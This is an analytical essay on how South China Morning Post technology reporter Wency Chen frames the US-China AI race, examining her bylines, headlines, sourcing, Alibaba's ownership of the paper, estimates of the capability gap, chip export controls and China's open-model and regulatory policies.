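# How Wency Chen's reporting frames the US-China AI race

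## Who is Wency Chen, and which articles show how she frames the race?

Wency Chen is a technology journalist at the South China Morning Post (SCMP), an English-language newspaper in Hong Kong. She writes mostly about Chinese developers of AI models and apps, the firms that supply them, and foreign businesses that sell to China or compete with it. Much of this work touches on the US-China AI race, the contest to build and use the most capable AI systems. Two accurate stories about the race can leave readers with quite different impressions depending on their framing, which is the choice of what to put first, compare, explain and leave out.

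In this kind of reporting, compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Engineers call running a finished model inference, and the distinction between training and inference matters in China. Reporting on a livestream by the Chinese technology company Huawei, the South China Morning Post noted that leading Chinese models still relied on advanced US chips for training, while Huawei said its own chips could handle inference for the newest model from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up.

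Export controls are the US rules that limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington began restricting China's access to American AI chips in 2022, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026), and has changed the details several times since. *Bessent vs Lutnick* (2026), an explainer on ChinaTechNews.com, describes the recent changes. In December 2025 President Trump announced that the chipmaker Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. His administration relaxed the licensing rules in January 2026, but in November it tightened others, requiring licences for sales to buyers in named third countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China.

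An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learns in training, are published for anyone to download and run. News reports often call such models open source. In the South China Morning Post's *What a visit to China's AI labs reveals about the battle for global soft power* (2026), Dai Jiarun of Fudan University points out that the large ones still need expensive computing systems.

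### From KrASIA to the South China Morning Post

Before joining SCMP, Chen reported from Beijing for KrASIA, a news site about technology in Asia. Her KrASIA profile, *Wency Chen*, gives her beat as technology in Greater China and beyond. It also lists her studies at Columbia Journalism School and earlier reporting on art exhibitions, New York's public schools, LGBTQ+ rights and Asian immigrants. She was at the site by about autumn 2019, when it ran her story on a report that Huawei's shipments had grown 66 per cent in the third quarter. AI was one of many subjects she covered there, and her work includes a profile of Wiz.AI, which makes talkbots for companies in Southeast Asia, and a longer piece on how the video platform iQiyi was trying to attract young Chinese viewers.

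Chen covered disputes between Washington and Beijing as company news. In one KrASIA story, she reported that a US ban on the video app TikTok was held up and that a deal with the American companies Oracle and Walmart remained unresolved. The story mentions an adviser to "President-elect" Joe Biden, so it dates from between November 2020 and January 2021. Another story in the same list covers SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, and its N+1 manufacturing process.

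In April 2026 she and two SCMP colleagues wrote a story similar to the TikTok one, about Beijing's order blocking the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up that originated in China. This time China intervened rather than the US, but in both stories a government acts against a company from the other country and the reporters ask what will happen to the deal. Two stories more than five years apart don't prove a habit, but they suggest a pattern to look for in her other articles.

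It is unclear when she moved to SCMP. Her last datable KrASIA story is the one about TikTok, and the earliest dated SCMP article considered here appeared more than five years later, on 23 April 2026, so she could have changed employers at any time in between.

### Eight articles under her byline

The byline, which names an article's writer or writers, is the only safe basis for attributing an article to Chen. A search result that shows her name next to a headline doesn't prove that she wrote the article. SCMP has a large technology desk, and several of its reporters cover the same companies. For example, *Tencent's AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a 'long-term game'* (Deng, 2026) covers a subject that readers might associate with Chen, but the page lists Iris Deng as the only author.

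The South China Morning Post's *AI* feed on industry trends is more reliable evidence of which articles Chen wrote, because every item in it has an author field. It contains fifty items from 19 April to 15 May 2026. Chen's name is on seven of them, including five she wrote alone.

| Date (2026) | Writers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | Chen | Alibaba links its Qwen app to China Eastern Airlines, so that users can book flights by chatting |
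| 24 April | Vincent Chow, Chen | DeepSeek releases its V4 model |
| 28 April | Coco Feng, Chen, Vincent Chow | Whether Meta can unwind its purchase of Manus |
| 7 May | Chen | Samsung stops selling home appliances in mainland China |
| 8 May | Chen | Chinese suppliers of optical fibre and components, after Nvidia's pact with the US firm Corning |
| 11 May | Chen | China's place in an index of AI competitiveness in health and biotechnology |
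| 13 May | Chen | How ByteDance, TikTok's owner, hopes to profit from AI agents |

Chen shared the bylines on the DeepSeek and Manus stories, so nobody outside the newsroom can tell which reporter wrote which sentence. These two stories also deal most directly with rivalry between the countries, which makes Chen's own approach harder to isolate. Her co-writer Vincent Chow covers AI with a focus on how society copes with increasingly powerful systems, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports his work, according to the South China Morning Post's *Vincent Chow* page. Coco Feng, her other co-writer, joined the paper in 2019 and covers technology from the Greater Bay Area, the region around Hong Kong and Shenzhen, according to the paper's *Coco Feng* page.

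Chen alone wrote an eighth article, *AMD CEO Lisa Su visits China, touting AI chip compatibility with DeepSeek*, which she reported from Shanghai. Su heads Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main American rival.

Chen probably also wrote a ninth article, an essay on visits to Chinese AI labs that a Fudan University research centre reposted on 3 August 2026. It is a first-person account of a tour of labs, technology firms and think tanks in Shanghai and Hangzhou. Two of its photographs are credited to "Wency Chen", so she was evidently on the tour, but the repost has no byline. The essay contains far more open opinion about the contest than any of the other eight articles, but those opinions can only be attributed to an unnamed SCMP writer until an author field confirms that she wrote it.

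This sample consists of eight articles, seven of them from a single feed covering less than four weeks. It leaves out anything else Chen published in other months or other parts of the paper, so it cannot show whether her approach changed as the export rules did, or what share of her work concerns the race. Five of the articles, on DeepSeek, Manus, optical fibre, the health index and AMD, concern competition between China and the United States. The other three are business stories about Samsung, Alibaba and ByteDance, and their opening lines mention no American rival.

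### How to look for framing in a news report

Framing is easiest to see where the writer had an obvious alternative. In her 11 May story, Chen wrote that the index ranked China "behind only" the US and the UK. She could have written just as accurately that China trailed both countries, which would have sounded much more negative.

Headlines are the most visible part of the frame, but they are better evidence of how SCMP presented a story than of what Chen thought important, because editors at most newspapers write or rewrite them. The web address of the 24 April DeepSeek story contains the words "world leading efficiency", which probably come from an earlier headline. The headline in the feed omits efficiency and is about Huawei's promise of "full support" with new chips. The reporters are the same, but the emphasis has moved from the quality of the model to the Chinese hardware behind it.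 Deng's article on Tencent also has two headlines, but they differ only in the scientist's job title.

The opening paragraph is better evidence of Chen's framing than the headline, although editors work on that too. Her story on Samsung begins with the company's announcement that it would end appliance sales in mainland China. She then adds that Samsung is leaving a market "increasingly dominated by domestic rivals" and concentrating on semiconductors, which earn it far more. Of these two points, the headline includes only the second, as a "pivot to AI". A reader who saw only the headline would think the story was about Samsung's strategy, but the opening makes it partly about the strength of Chinese manufacturers.

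That example also shows how to tell what Chen says herself from what she reports others saying. She attributes the statement that Samsung would stop selling to the company, but the phrase about domestic rivals has no attribution in that sentence, so it stands as her own account. In the DeepSeek story, she attributes the claim that V4 is competitive with leading US models to DeepSeek with the words "it said". A summary can easily lose this distinction. When Chen reports the opinion of an executive, analyst or official, that is not evidence that she shares it.

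It still matters whom she quotes and in what order. The ByteDance story opens with the company's bet on cheaper processing, then turns to Li Guodong, the chief architect of its agent tool, who said agents accounted for a single-digit percentage of usage but were growing. The first person quoted is therefore someone selling the product. The Manus story starts with analysts, and its opening sentence takes three adjectives from them, all about how hard the deal would be to undo. If it had begun with China's economic planners explaining their order, or with Meta defending its purchase, the same facts could have read as a story about legality.

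Omissions are the hardest part to judge because the feed contains only the headline and first few sentences of each article, and a fact missing there may well appear later. Criticizing Chen for leaving something out requires reading the whole article and having some reason to think the fact was available and relevant when she wrote.

The word "race" is also a frame. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that AI companies have pushed the idea of a race with China because it serves them. It opens with Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America "Must Win the AI War". Writers at SCMP also disagree about the frame. Lucy Quaggin's headline in the paper's industry feed describes China and the US as battling "for global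 supremacy", while Brian Y. S. Wong, in an opinion piece, objects to the habit of describing AI as a matter of "two bitter rivals".

Four of the fifty headlines in that feed use the word "race", and none of those four stories is by Chen. The word appears in the opening lines of only one of her seven stories there, the one on the health index, where she describes a "race to apply AI" that is moving from chatbots into medicine. That race is among industries and developers at least as much as between two governments. Because there are so few articles and editors control the headlines, the count is only weak evidence that she is less inclined to use the word than some of her colleagues.

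### Alibaba's newspaper

Alibaba Group Holding owns the South China Morning Post (SCMP) and competes in the race the paper covers. It develops Qwen, one of China's most capable families of open-weight models. The paper discloses the ownership. Ke Meng mentions it in an opinion piece of 29 March 2026 in the paper's *AI* feed on science, and the essay on the lab visits has a similar disclosure where it discusses Ant Group, an Alibaba affiliate.

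Critics worry about this arrangement because a Chinese technology company has commercial interests in how the press covers Chinese technology and has to stay on reasonable terms with Beijing. According to the encyclopedia article *South China Morning Post*, Joe Tsai, then Alibaba's executive vice-chairman, replied that the fear for the paper's editorial independence "reflects a bias of its own", and that China was too important for there to be a single thesis about it. He also complained that mainstream Western news organisations viewed China as a communist state and treated everything else about it as following from that.

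Tsai's argument about framing is partly fair. Western coverage has frames too, and a paper with a different owner may notice things that others miss. But the critics were asking whether Alibaba would interfere, and a case for more variety in China coverage does not settle that. If anything, Tsai's answer confirms that the owner had views about how journalists should cover the country, though it is not evidence that those views ever influenced a reporter's copy.

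Ownership alone is also not evidence of influence on any given article by Chen. Two of the eight articles, the airline story and the one about AMD, involve Alibaba's products. In the airline story, Alibaba "pushes" its app into "real-world services", which sounds more like an achievement than ByteDance's "betting" in the story of 13 May. But Chen's colleague Ben Jiang, writing about Alibaba's shopping plans that same week, has Alibaba "betting" as well, so the choice of verb is newsroom habit. Stronger evidence of influence would be an instruction to staff, for example, or a difference between the treatment of Alibaba and its rivals that held up over many articles and several reporters.

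## How do her articles present the capability gap and the shortage of computing power?

The capability gap is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, measured in months or in scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. None of Chen's signed articles considered here opens with a figure for the gap. They compare China with America indirectly, in coverage of a product launch or a chip executive's travels.

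Three articles from other SCMP feeds add to the eight already described. The earliest is dated 22 January 2026, three months before the others, and shows that Chen was already writing for the paper by then. It is in the paper's *Liang Wenfeng* feed, which collects stories connected with DeepSeek's founder. Chen reports that the search company Baidu has launched Ernie 5.0, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and that Baidu's AI assistant has 200 million monthly users. She adds that the model has climbed the rankings since November, citing LMArena, a website where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers. American models compete there too, so a higher rank is informative, but it doesn't show how far ahead the leader is.

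Twelve days before that story, some of the best-known people in Chinese AI had met in Beijing for AGI-Next, a summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's work on Qwen, put the chance of a Chinese company surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years below 20 per cent. Egypt Independent quotes Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, as saying the gap "may be widening". eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* draws on SCMP's reporting of the summit, but no byline connects Chen with that coverage.

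The Baidu story opens without this pessimism, which is normal for a product report, but someone who read nothing else would have thought January was a good month for Chinese AI.

The 24 April story includes DeepSeek's claim that V4 is competitive with leading US models, but the claim doesn't quantify the gap. In a separate South China Morning Post story that day, two of Chen's colleagues reported on a memo by Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser. Kratsios complained of unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and said it let developers, mainly in China, release models that "appear to match" their rivals. If he is right, copying could partly explain why DeepSeek or any other developer scores close to its rivals on benchmarks.

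Chen's South China Morning Post article on Intel, from about the same week, begins with the American company's good news. She quotes its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, who told investors that the CPU, the general-purpose processor, was again the "indispensable foundation of the AI era". Intel sells CPUs, so Tan has an interest in making this claim, and Chen includes his assurance that it is not "just our wishful thinking". The article's web address ends with "where China stands", so China is its second subject.

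These openings do not describe the gap as closing or widening, and their tone does not change between January and May. The sample includes none of her articles from January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model convinced many people that China had nearly caught up, so it does not show whether she treated the gap differently then.

### Why chips are scarce, and what companies do about it

In most accounts of China's compute shortage, American rules limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy. With fewer chips, the firms train less and serve fewer users, so they make their software more efficient, turn to Chinese chips and count on cheap electricity.

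The South China Morning Post (SCMP) had published most of this argument by August 2024, in an unsigned story that The Star also ran as *Tech war*. Nearly every step in it relies on a source's claim. The author Winston Ma says that the lack of advanced chips drives the push for efficiency. Wang Tao, an executive at a centre named after Huawei's Kunpeng processors, says that Huawei's Ascend 910B reached between 80 and 120 per cent of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some training tests. That range is wide, and Nvidia had already replaced the A100 with a faster chip. A month earlier, the finance chief of the computing firm Kingsoft Cloud conceded in another unsigned SCMP story, *China's talent and infrastructure are strengths in AI race with US* (2024), that Chinese companies had smaller budgets and fewer good chips, then praised the speed of Chinese construction.

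Chen's own stories tend to cover one link at a time. The V4 report is about Chinese chips as a substitute. A story of 19 May 2026, written with Minxiao Chang and Eunice Xu and published in South China Morning Post's *Semiconductors* feed, is about export controls. It begins with analysts who saw a meeting between AMD's Lisa Su and Vice-Premier He Lifeng as a sign of a "potential loosening" of American export policy, which could reopen sales of AI chips to some Chinese firms.

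The analysts read a lot into the meeting, since neither He Lifeng nor Su issues American export licences. It is good evidence that AMD wants to sell and that Beijing is glad to receive the company, but the inference about Washington is entirely the analysts' own. The American rules of November on sales through third countries went in the opposite direction. The headline, that the meeting "raises optimism about US AI chip imports", also takes the buyer's point of view. An American editor would probably have written "exports", and might have written about worry instead of optimism.

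Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has provided evidence of the controls' effect. He named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his company's main constraint, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Liang would gain from an end to the embargo, but he was also admitting a weakness, which makes his statement more believable. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which Blablová and Rahman wrote for the research group Epoch AI, adds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia's chips.

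Speakers at the January summit said American computing infrastructure was ten to a hundred times larger than China's, and that this gap forced Chinese firms to concentrate on current projects. The figure is an estimate by people in the industry, and the range is very wide.

The claim that scarcity makes firms efficient is harder to test. DeepSeek's technical papers show the company working on cheaper training, but they can't show that the controls caused it, because everyone who trains large models wants to pay less. The most famous number from the R1 period, $5.576 million, also proves less than people thought. CSIS's *DeepSeek* traces it to the final training run of the V3 model alone, which took 2,788,000 hours of chip time at an assumed two dollars an hour. The figure excludes hundreds of earlier experiments. RAND suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency may be partly due to a cluster of 10,000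 Nvidia A100 chips that it bought before the controls.

The chain also leaves out causes other than US policy. Memory chips were scarce and expensive worldwide in 2026, which explains some of the rise in Chinese costs. Particle News' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking US* mentions reports that Beijing urged some firms to pause their orders of Nvidia's H200, which, if true, would also have contributed to the shortage.

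### The essay on the lab visits, from headline to last source

The longest piece that may be Chen's is the South China Morning Post essay on the lab visits. Because her authorship is unconfirmed, this section refers to "the writer" when discussing it. The essay appeared in summer 2026, soon after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

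The essay's headline refers to a "battle for global soft power", and the essay opens with a wall painting at a Shanghai institute. The painting is an ink-wash map of the AI world that shows chipmakers as mountains on islands. Visitors pressed their palms against a giant model of a silicon chip to get in. One asks why Huawei's chip stands at the estuary, and a staff member keeps reminding the guests that the map is art, not an official statement.

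The essay first mentions the United States in its eighth paragraph, where Chen writes that the contest between the two countries has gone "far beyond a race for chips, models and benchmark scores" and become a struggle over who sets the rules. This is her own judgement, given without a source, and it conveniently removes the need to say which country leads on benchmarks. Two paragraphs later, the essay gives Kimi K3's size and says that it has revived a debate in Washington about security, but does not compare it with an American model.

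Chips appear throughout the essay as decoration, but it doesn't mention the export controls. It comes closest to discussing a shortage of compute when Dai Jiarun remarks on the expense of running large models. Its sources are concerned about other barriers, such as restricted access to models and the visa refusals that brought one professor back to China.

The writer cites Trump on a plan for talks in September. Every other source who gives an opinion works in China. They include a safety team leader at Ant Group, Yao Xu, who is secretary-general of the research centre that later reposted the essay, and, last, an unnamed industry representative. The representative describes heated meetings about technical standards, which the writer finds reassuring.

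Researchers at Dai's laboratory raise a good objection to the contest itself. They warn that splitting the world's AI researchers into camps destroys the shared benchmarks and evidence that everybody needs. But nobody in the essay disputes the claim that the contest has moved on from chips, although many people could have. In January the heads of Chinese labs had named chips as their main handicap, and in May, as Coco Feng reported for SCMP, Trump and Chinese officials had discussed Nvidia's H200 in Beijing.

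### How Vincent Chow and others describe the gap

Chow wrote about the same summer and emphasized the gap. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026), published on 22 July, treats the narrowing as a given and focuses on how America will respond. In the subheading, Chinese advances are putting "pressure on US rivals" and American policy is at a "crucial crossroads".

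On 1 January, Chow described DeepSeek as trying to keep up with better-funded American rivals that had more computing power, and on 13 January he again mentioned its "deficit in computational power". Over seven months, his emphasis moved from what Chinese firms lack to what they have gained. The subjects also differ, a training method in one case and foreign policy in the other, which may account for much of the shift.

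Minxiao Chang, who shared the AMD byline with Chen, used a similar frame in June. The headline of Chang (2026), *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, presents Chinese companies as advancing under pressure, and the version on the page itself describes them as striving to "narrow gap with US rivals". With the unsigned 2024 story, that makes three SCMP pieces framed around a narrowing gap, none of them known to be Chen's.

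The evidence doesn't show that Chen is more sceptical than her colleagues. She mostly reports on companies and products, so the gap is background in her articles, whereas it is the main subject of Chow's July article, which ran in the diplomacy section. If anything is particular to Chen, it is that she takes the comparison from her sources, DeepSeek in one story and a leaderboard in another. The essay resembles Chow's article in that both present Washington as reacting to China's actions.

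### How large the gap is

Estimates of the gap depend heavily on who measures it and what they measure. Recorded Future, a security company, published *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) four months after R1. Chi Zhang, an Alibaba Cloud manager, gave a figure at a summit in June 2026. Xinmei Shen reported it for the South China Morning Post (2026), in an article noting that Alibaba owns the newspaper. The state-run China Daily published *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The two most recent estimates that give the gap in months are Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) and Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

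| Date | Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Recorded Future | Chinese and US models | 3 to 6 months |
| June 2026 | Chi Zhang, in the South China Morning Post | China and the US in frontier models | 100 days |
| October 2026 | China Daily | Performance of the top models of each country | about 3 per cent |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, in cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
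| December 2026 | Sebastian Raschka | Best open-weight model (the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro) and the best public closed ones | about 3 months |

The estimates in months have changed little, from three to six months in May 2025 to about three in December 2026. Since the methods differ, that could be a small improvement or none. Chinese and American models both became far better in that time. "Narrowing" is true of China Daily's measure, in which the difference in performance had fallen to the lowest on record, but much less clearly true of the gap in months. A percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores were rising, and when both countries' models are near the top of a test, three per cent may be the largest difference the test allows.

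Raschka and Epoch AI differ because Raschka uses Artificial Analysis's scores for general ability, while Epoch AI looks at one skill, in which American developers have been especially strong. In April, Chang reported in the South China Morning Post's *Alibaba Cloud* feed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws by itself, seemingly better than the usual tools.

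Both also compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with America. Some Chinese firms keep their newest models closed, so China's best model may be better than its best open-weight one.

Unreleased American models probably matter more. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. At the January summit, according to Particle News, Tang Jie had cautioned that undisclosed American models could mean the gap was growing even while China's public releases looked strong. Measurements of public models can't capture this gap. His warning can't be quantified either, and Chinese labs may have unreleased models of their own, but it is a reason to treat three months as the gap between products on sale rather than between laboratories.

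Blablová and Rahman, who measure hardware, find that Chinese chips have been catching up in computing power and data transfer, but they don't expect China to leap ahead. A country can be three months behind in models and much further behind in chips if its firms use foreign hardware and get more out of each chip. Zhang's 100 days also doesn't contradict the odds that Lin gave in January, because a country can stay close behind for years without overtaking its rival. Both men were at Alibaba when they spoke, so the news about China that comes from SCMP's owner isn't all good.

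Brookings, a think tank in Washington, has a more basic objection, that the idea of a single race oversimplifies two countries with different goals. A paper by Chinese scholars, which the South China Morning Post covered in June, partly supports this view. The scholars found the US far ahead in advanced chips and AI infrastructure and China clearly ahead in energy and applications, with the gap in models shrinking to "a manageable range". If the aim is to put AI to work across an economy, readers learn more about China's progress from Chen's stories about booking flights in the Qwen app, or about ByteDance's agents, than from a benchmark score. But putting AI to work and developing better models require the same chips. Lin said in January that everyday demand was already using most of China's computing capacity, leaving little for research on next-generation models.

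## How do her articles connect open models, state guidance and regulation?

When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Vincent Chow and Chen called it "open-source" in the first sentence of their South China Morning Post story and contrasted it with "closed-source" models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They then report that V4-pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than any earlier DeepSeek model, and that V4-flash has 284 billion. They don't explain in the opening why the Chinese company gives its model away and the American ones don't.

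"Open source" is a loose label. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, a policy brief on Chinese open-weight models, describes a range from models only the developer can use to models anyone can download under various licences. Many people argue that a model is truly open source only if the developer also shares the training data and training code, which few do. By that standard, most of the Chinese models that newspapers call open source are only open-weight. A company that downloads the weights can run and adapt the model, but it can't rebuild it or check what the developer trained it on.

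In Chen's ByteDance story, "open-source" refers to OpenClaw, an AI agent whose code is public. In another article she uses the word for published weights, and neither opening explains the difference. A reader could mistakenly think that DeepSeek had published everything needed to build V4, though this usage is hardly a fault in a business story, and her colleagues write the same way.

### Reasons for giving a model away

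Chen's article on ByteDance comes closest among her articles to explaining how companies make money from free software. ByteDance's cloud unit built ArkClaw, a tool based on OpenClaw, and hopes to profit from the processing it sells to users. Agents work through long tasks by themselves and use many tokens, the small units of text by which cloud companies bill their customers. This commercial explanation comes from ByteDance, which didn't write OpenClaw. The article therefore explains why a company would use open software, but not why it would release its own model.

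Chow addressed that question on 2 April, in a story without Chen's byline. He reported that Alibaba Cloud and the start-up Zhipu had decided not to open-source some of their latest models because they wanted to collect the full value of the models' use through their own paid channels. He added that the most powerful models were becoming too large for many customers to run on local hardware. None of the companies said it was giving up open source. Still, if a company can stop releasing weights when it expects to earn more by keeping them private, its earlier releases were probably business decisions too.

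Limited resources are another explanation for open release. Chan, an analyst whom Scientific American interviewed about Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, said Chinese labs talk about their shortage of compute "all the time". A lab with too few chips can't serve many foreign customers itself, but if it publishes the weights, hosting companies such as Databricks can run the model on their own machines and serve those customers instead. Chan thinks the chip restrictions make open release more attractive but don't fully explain it.

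When a model is open, the company hosting it can collect the fee instead of the developer. A developer that could have served those customers itself loses business, but one that is short of chips gains from letting others run its model. This difference may explain why Alibaba, which has a large cloud division, held some models back while Moonshot published its biggest. Zhipu, a start-up that also held models back, fits this explanation less well.

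Open release also wins developers, and several of Chen's colleagues reported on this within days of her V4 story. Iris Deng wrote in the South China Morning Post that OpenClaw had made V4-flash its default model two days after the launch. Xinmei Shen reported that a laboratory backed by the Hong Kong government was preparing its own model, based on V4 and adapted to local needs, which it hoped to export as "sovereign AI". Minxiao Chang found that, in the month to 18 April, four of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, were Chinese. The ranking is good evidence of popularity with these developers but weaker evidence about large companies, which often buy directly from a supplier.

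Accounts differ on how far open release is a national strategy. Interconnected's *Chinese Open Source*, a history by a newsletter writer who has followed the subject for more than five years, traces the government's shift from ambivalence and occasional hostility to full support for open source as part of its innovation and soft power strategy. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* argues that companies probably chose the approach first. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives weight to both government policy and company strategy. Beijing promoted AI for developing countries at the United Nations in 2024, but CIGI finds that official initiatives alone don't explain the releases.

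The companies' shifts in strategy support the view that they acted before the state did. Stanford HAI notes that Baidu, which used to keep its models closed, now releases the weights of some flagship models, while Alibaba and Zhipu have moved partway toward closed models. Companies following a single national plan would be unlikely to move in opposite directions. The plan seems to have come later and encouraged a practice that was already popular.

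The openings of Chen's signed articles do not mention any of this debate. The essay on the lab visits has "soft power" in its headline, which suggests the national explanation, but whether she wrote it is unconfirmed.

### A national plan and the companies it covers

On 3 April 2026 the South China Morning Post ran three stories that show how its reporters divided up the subject. Chow reported that ten government bodies and institutions had ordered companies working on AI to set up internal ethics review committees, effective immediately. Ben Jiang covered an official campaign to build a network that would give small businesses cheaper computing. Chen wrote that Xiaomi was raising the prices of three phones by about 200 yuan (US$29) because memory chips had become so expensive. The state regulates AI in the first story and plans computing infrastructure in the second, but it doesn't appear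 in the opening of Chen's.

Most of her other stories from that spring are similar. The state does have a part in the airline story, because China Eastern, the first outside partner for Alibaba's Qwen app, is state-owned, but Chen's opening describes the airline like any other business partner.

The most important plan behind such deals is "AI Plus". The State Council (2025), China's cabinet, dated the document 21 August 2025 and published it five days later. It calls for more data, compute and trained people, and particularly emphasises an open-source AI ecosystem. Its targets are for use rather than model quality. According to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+”Action Plan*, agents, smart devices and similar applications should reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Adoption could mean anything from daily use to owning a phone with AI features,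 so officials will have some freedom to decide whether they have met the target.

The plan also combines promotion of AI with regulation. Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy* lists a role for state capital alongside long-term private investors, the opening of publicly funded datasets, new AI legislation, and improvements to the system that requires developers to undergo security assessments and file their services with the authorities.

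None of Chen's signed articles considered here is about AI Plus, but she often writes about the kinds of products the plan is meant to spread, including agents such as Alibaba's booking service and ByteDance's ArkClaw, and devices such as Xiaomi's phones. In her openings, she presents them as products that companies want to sell. Leaving the plan out is reasonable, because Alibaba would want people to book flights in its app with or without a national target. But a reader who follows only these stories could miss how much the government wants these products to succeed.

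### Labels, a conference and Nvidia's chips

The rules on labelling AI-generated content have much less to do with competition. Four agencies, including the internet regulator and the police ministry, issued them on 14 March 2025, according to *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), and they took effect on 1 September. They cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (Inside Privacy) explains that providers must add a visible label where the content might mislead people, and must also put the provider's name and a content ID in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for these labels and reinforce them.

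The stated reason for the labelling rules is public harm. IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements* reproduces a China Daily report in which the regulator's spokesperson spoke of ending the misuse of generative AI. China Daily gave the spread of false information as the other target. In China, "false information" can also mean political speech that officials dislike. A system that warns viewers about a fake video can also help the authorities trace a satirical one, so regulation is hard to separate from censorship in this case. None of Chen's article openings discussed here shows the state as a censor.

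The rules also fit awkwardly with the encouragement of open models. They apply to the services and platforms that Chinese users see, but someone abroad who runs downloaded weights on a private computer can leave out the labels.

SCMP reported on the rollout, and Engadget's *Chinese social media platforms roll out labels for AI-generated material* drew on its story, but no byline links the SCMP story to Chen.

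The same is true of the World AI Conference, held every July in Shanghai. China used the 2025 meeting to launch a "Global AI Governance Action Plan". The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* places the plan in a longer effort, going back to 2017, to make the country a global leader in AI by 2030. Cao (2026) wrote SCMP's look back at the 2026 conference, her sixth, in *Heat, hardware and high stakes at China’s biggest World AI Conference*.

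Official instructions on Nvidia's chips are harder to describe, because outsiders know of them mainly from press reports, such as those about paused H200 orders. Chen's AMD story of 19 May opens with hopes of a change in Washington, as though American permission were the only obstacle. If the H200 reports were right, Beijing's permission mattered as well, and a chip company with an American licence could still be unable to sell in China.

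### How she and her colleagues wrote about an order from Beijing

Chen's only signed story here about a Chinese regulatory decision is the 28 April article on Manus, written with Coco Feng and Vincent Chow. It covers an order against one company rather than a general rule, but it still shows whether the reporters connect regulation with safety or with industrial advantage.

The South China Morning Post story opens with analysts' remarks on undoing Meta's purchase of Manus, followed by the order itself, the price of US$2 billion, and the four months that had passed since the companies announced the deal. The reporters then mention that Manus had already given Meta's employees accounts with unlimited use. These first few sentences don't mention any danger to the public or any fear that China would lose valuable technology to an American company. The description of Manus as the developer of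 what it called the world's first general AI agent comes closest to suggesting the second concern. The headline is about how Beijing will "exert its authority", not whether the order was justified.

The story that Feng and Chow wrote the day before, without Chen, gives more detail about the regulator. It names the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planner, as the body that blocked the deal. If the internet regulator had issued the order, readers might have suspected that the motive was a concern about content or data, but an economic planner is more likely to be concerned with who will own an industry. The later story opens by mentioning only "Beijing's order". The paper had given the details a day earlier, so the reporters may have wanted to move on to the consequences.

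Within two weeks, Ben Jiang reported that MiroMind, a start-up owned by the Chinese billionaire Chen Tianqiao, was suspending its services in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. He presented this as a sign that some of the country's most internationally ambitious companies were retreating from their home market after the Manus affair. The rule was meant to keep technology in China, but it may have encouraged Chen Tianqiao to take his business elsewhere.

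Chow's story on the ethics committees connects regulation with progress much more openly. Its first sentence gives the requirement, and its second adds that policymakers want rapid progress in AI to continue in a "healthy" way. This is the officials' own argument that safety rules are a condition for growth.

Chen treats American rules much as she treats Chinese ones. Her Manus and AMD stories both open with analysts rather than the government's reasons, and both are about what a government's decision will mean for an American company. The Manus story covers how Meta can comply, and the AMD story covers whether AMD might soon be free to sell. By contrast, Dewey Sim's 30 April report for SCMP opens with testimony to a US congressional commission that China collects American data and could use it in a war over Taiwan, so readers get the full force of Washington's security argument. Chen had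 two co-writers on each of her stories, so the even treatment may reflect the technology desk's approach as much as hers.

In her story on the health index, Chen writes that the race to apply AI is moving into "regulated, data-heavy industries" such as drug discovery and diagnostics. She treats regulation here as a feature of the market that companies have to cope with in order to sell there, and she generally approaches rules this way.

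### Whether open models are a security risk

Two SCMP pieces from July 2026, neither by Chen, addressed the larger argument about open models. Xinmei Shen reported on their security risks, and an editorial called China's open-source approach unstoppable. The editorial gives the newspaper's opinion, so it isn't evidence of what Chen or any other reporter believes. Alibaba, which owns the paper, is also one of the main developers of the models the editorial praised, so there is more reason for caution with the editorial than with a report on an airline app.

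"Unstoppable" is true in the sense that nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But companies can stop releasing new ones, and Alibaba itself had kept back some of its latest models three months earlier.

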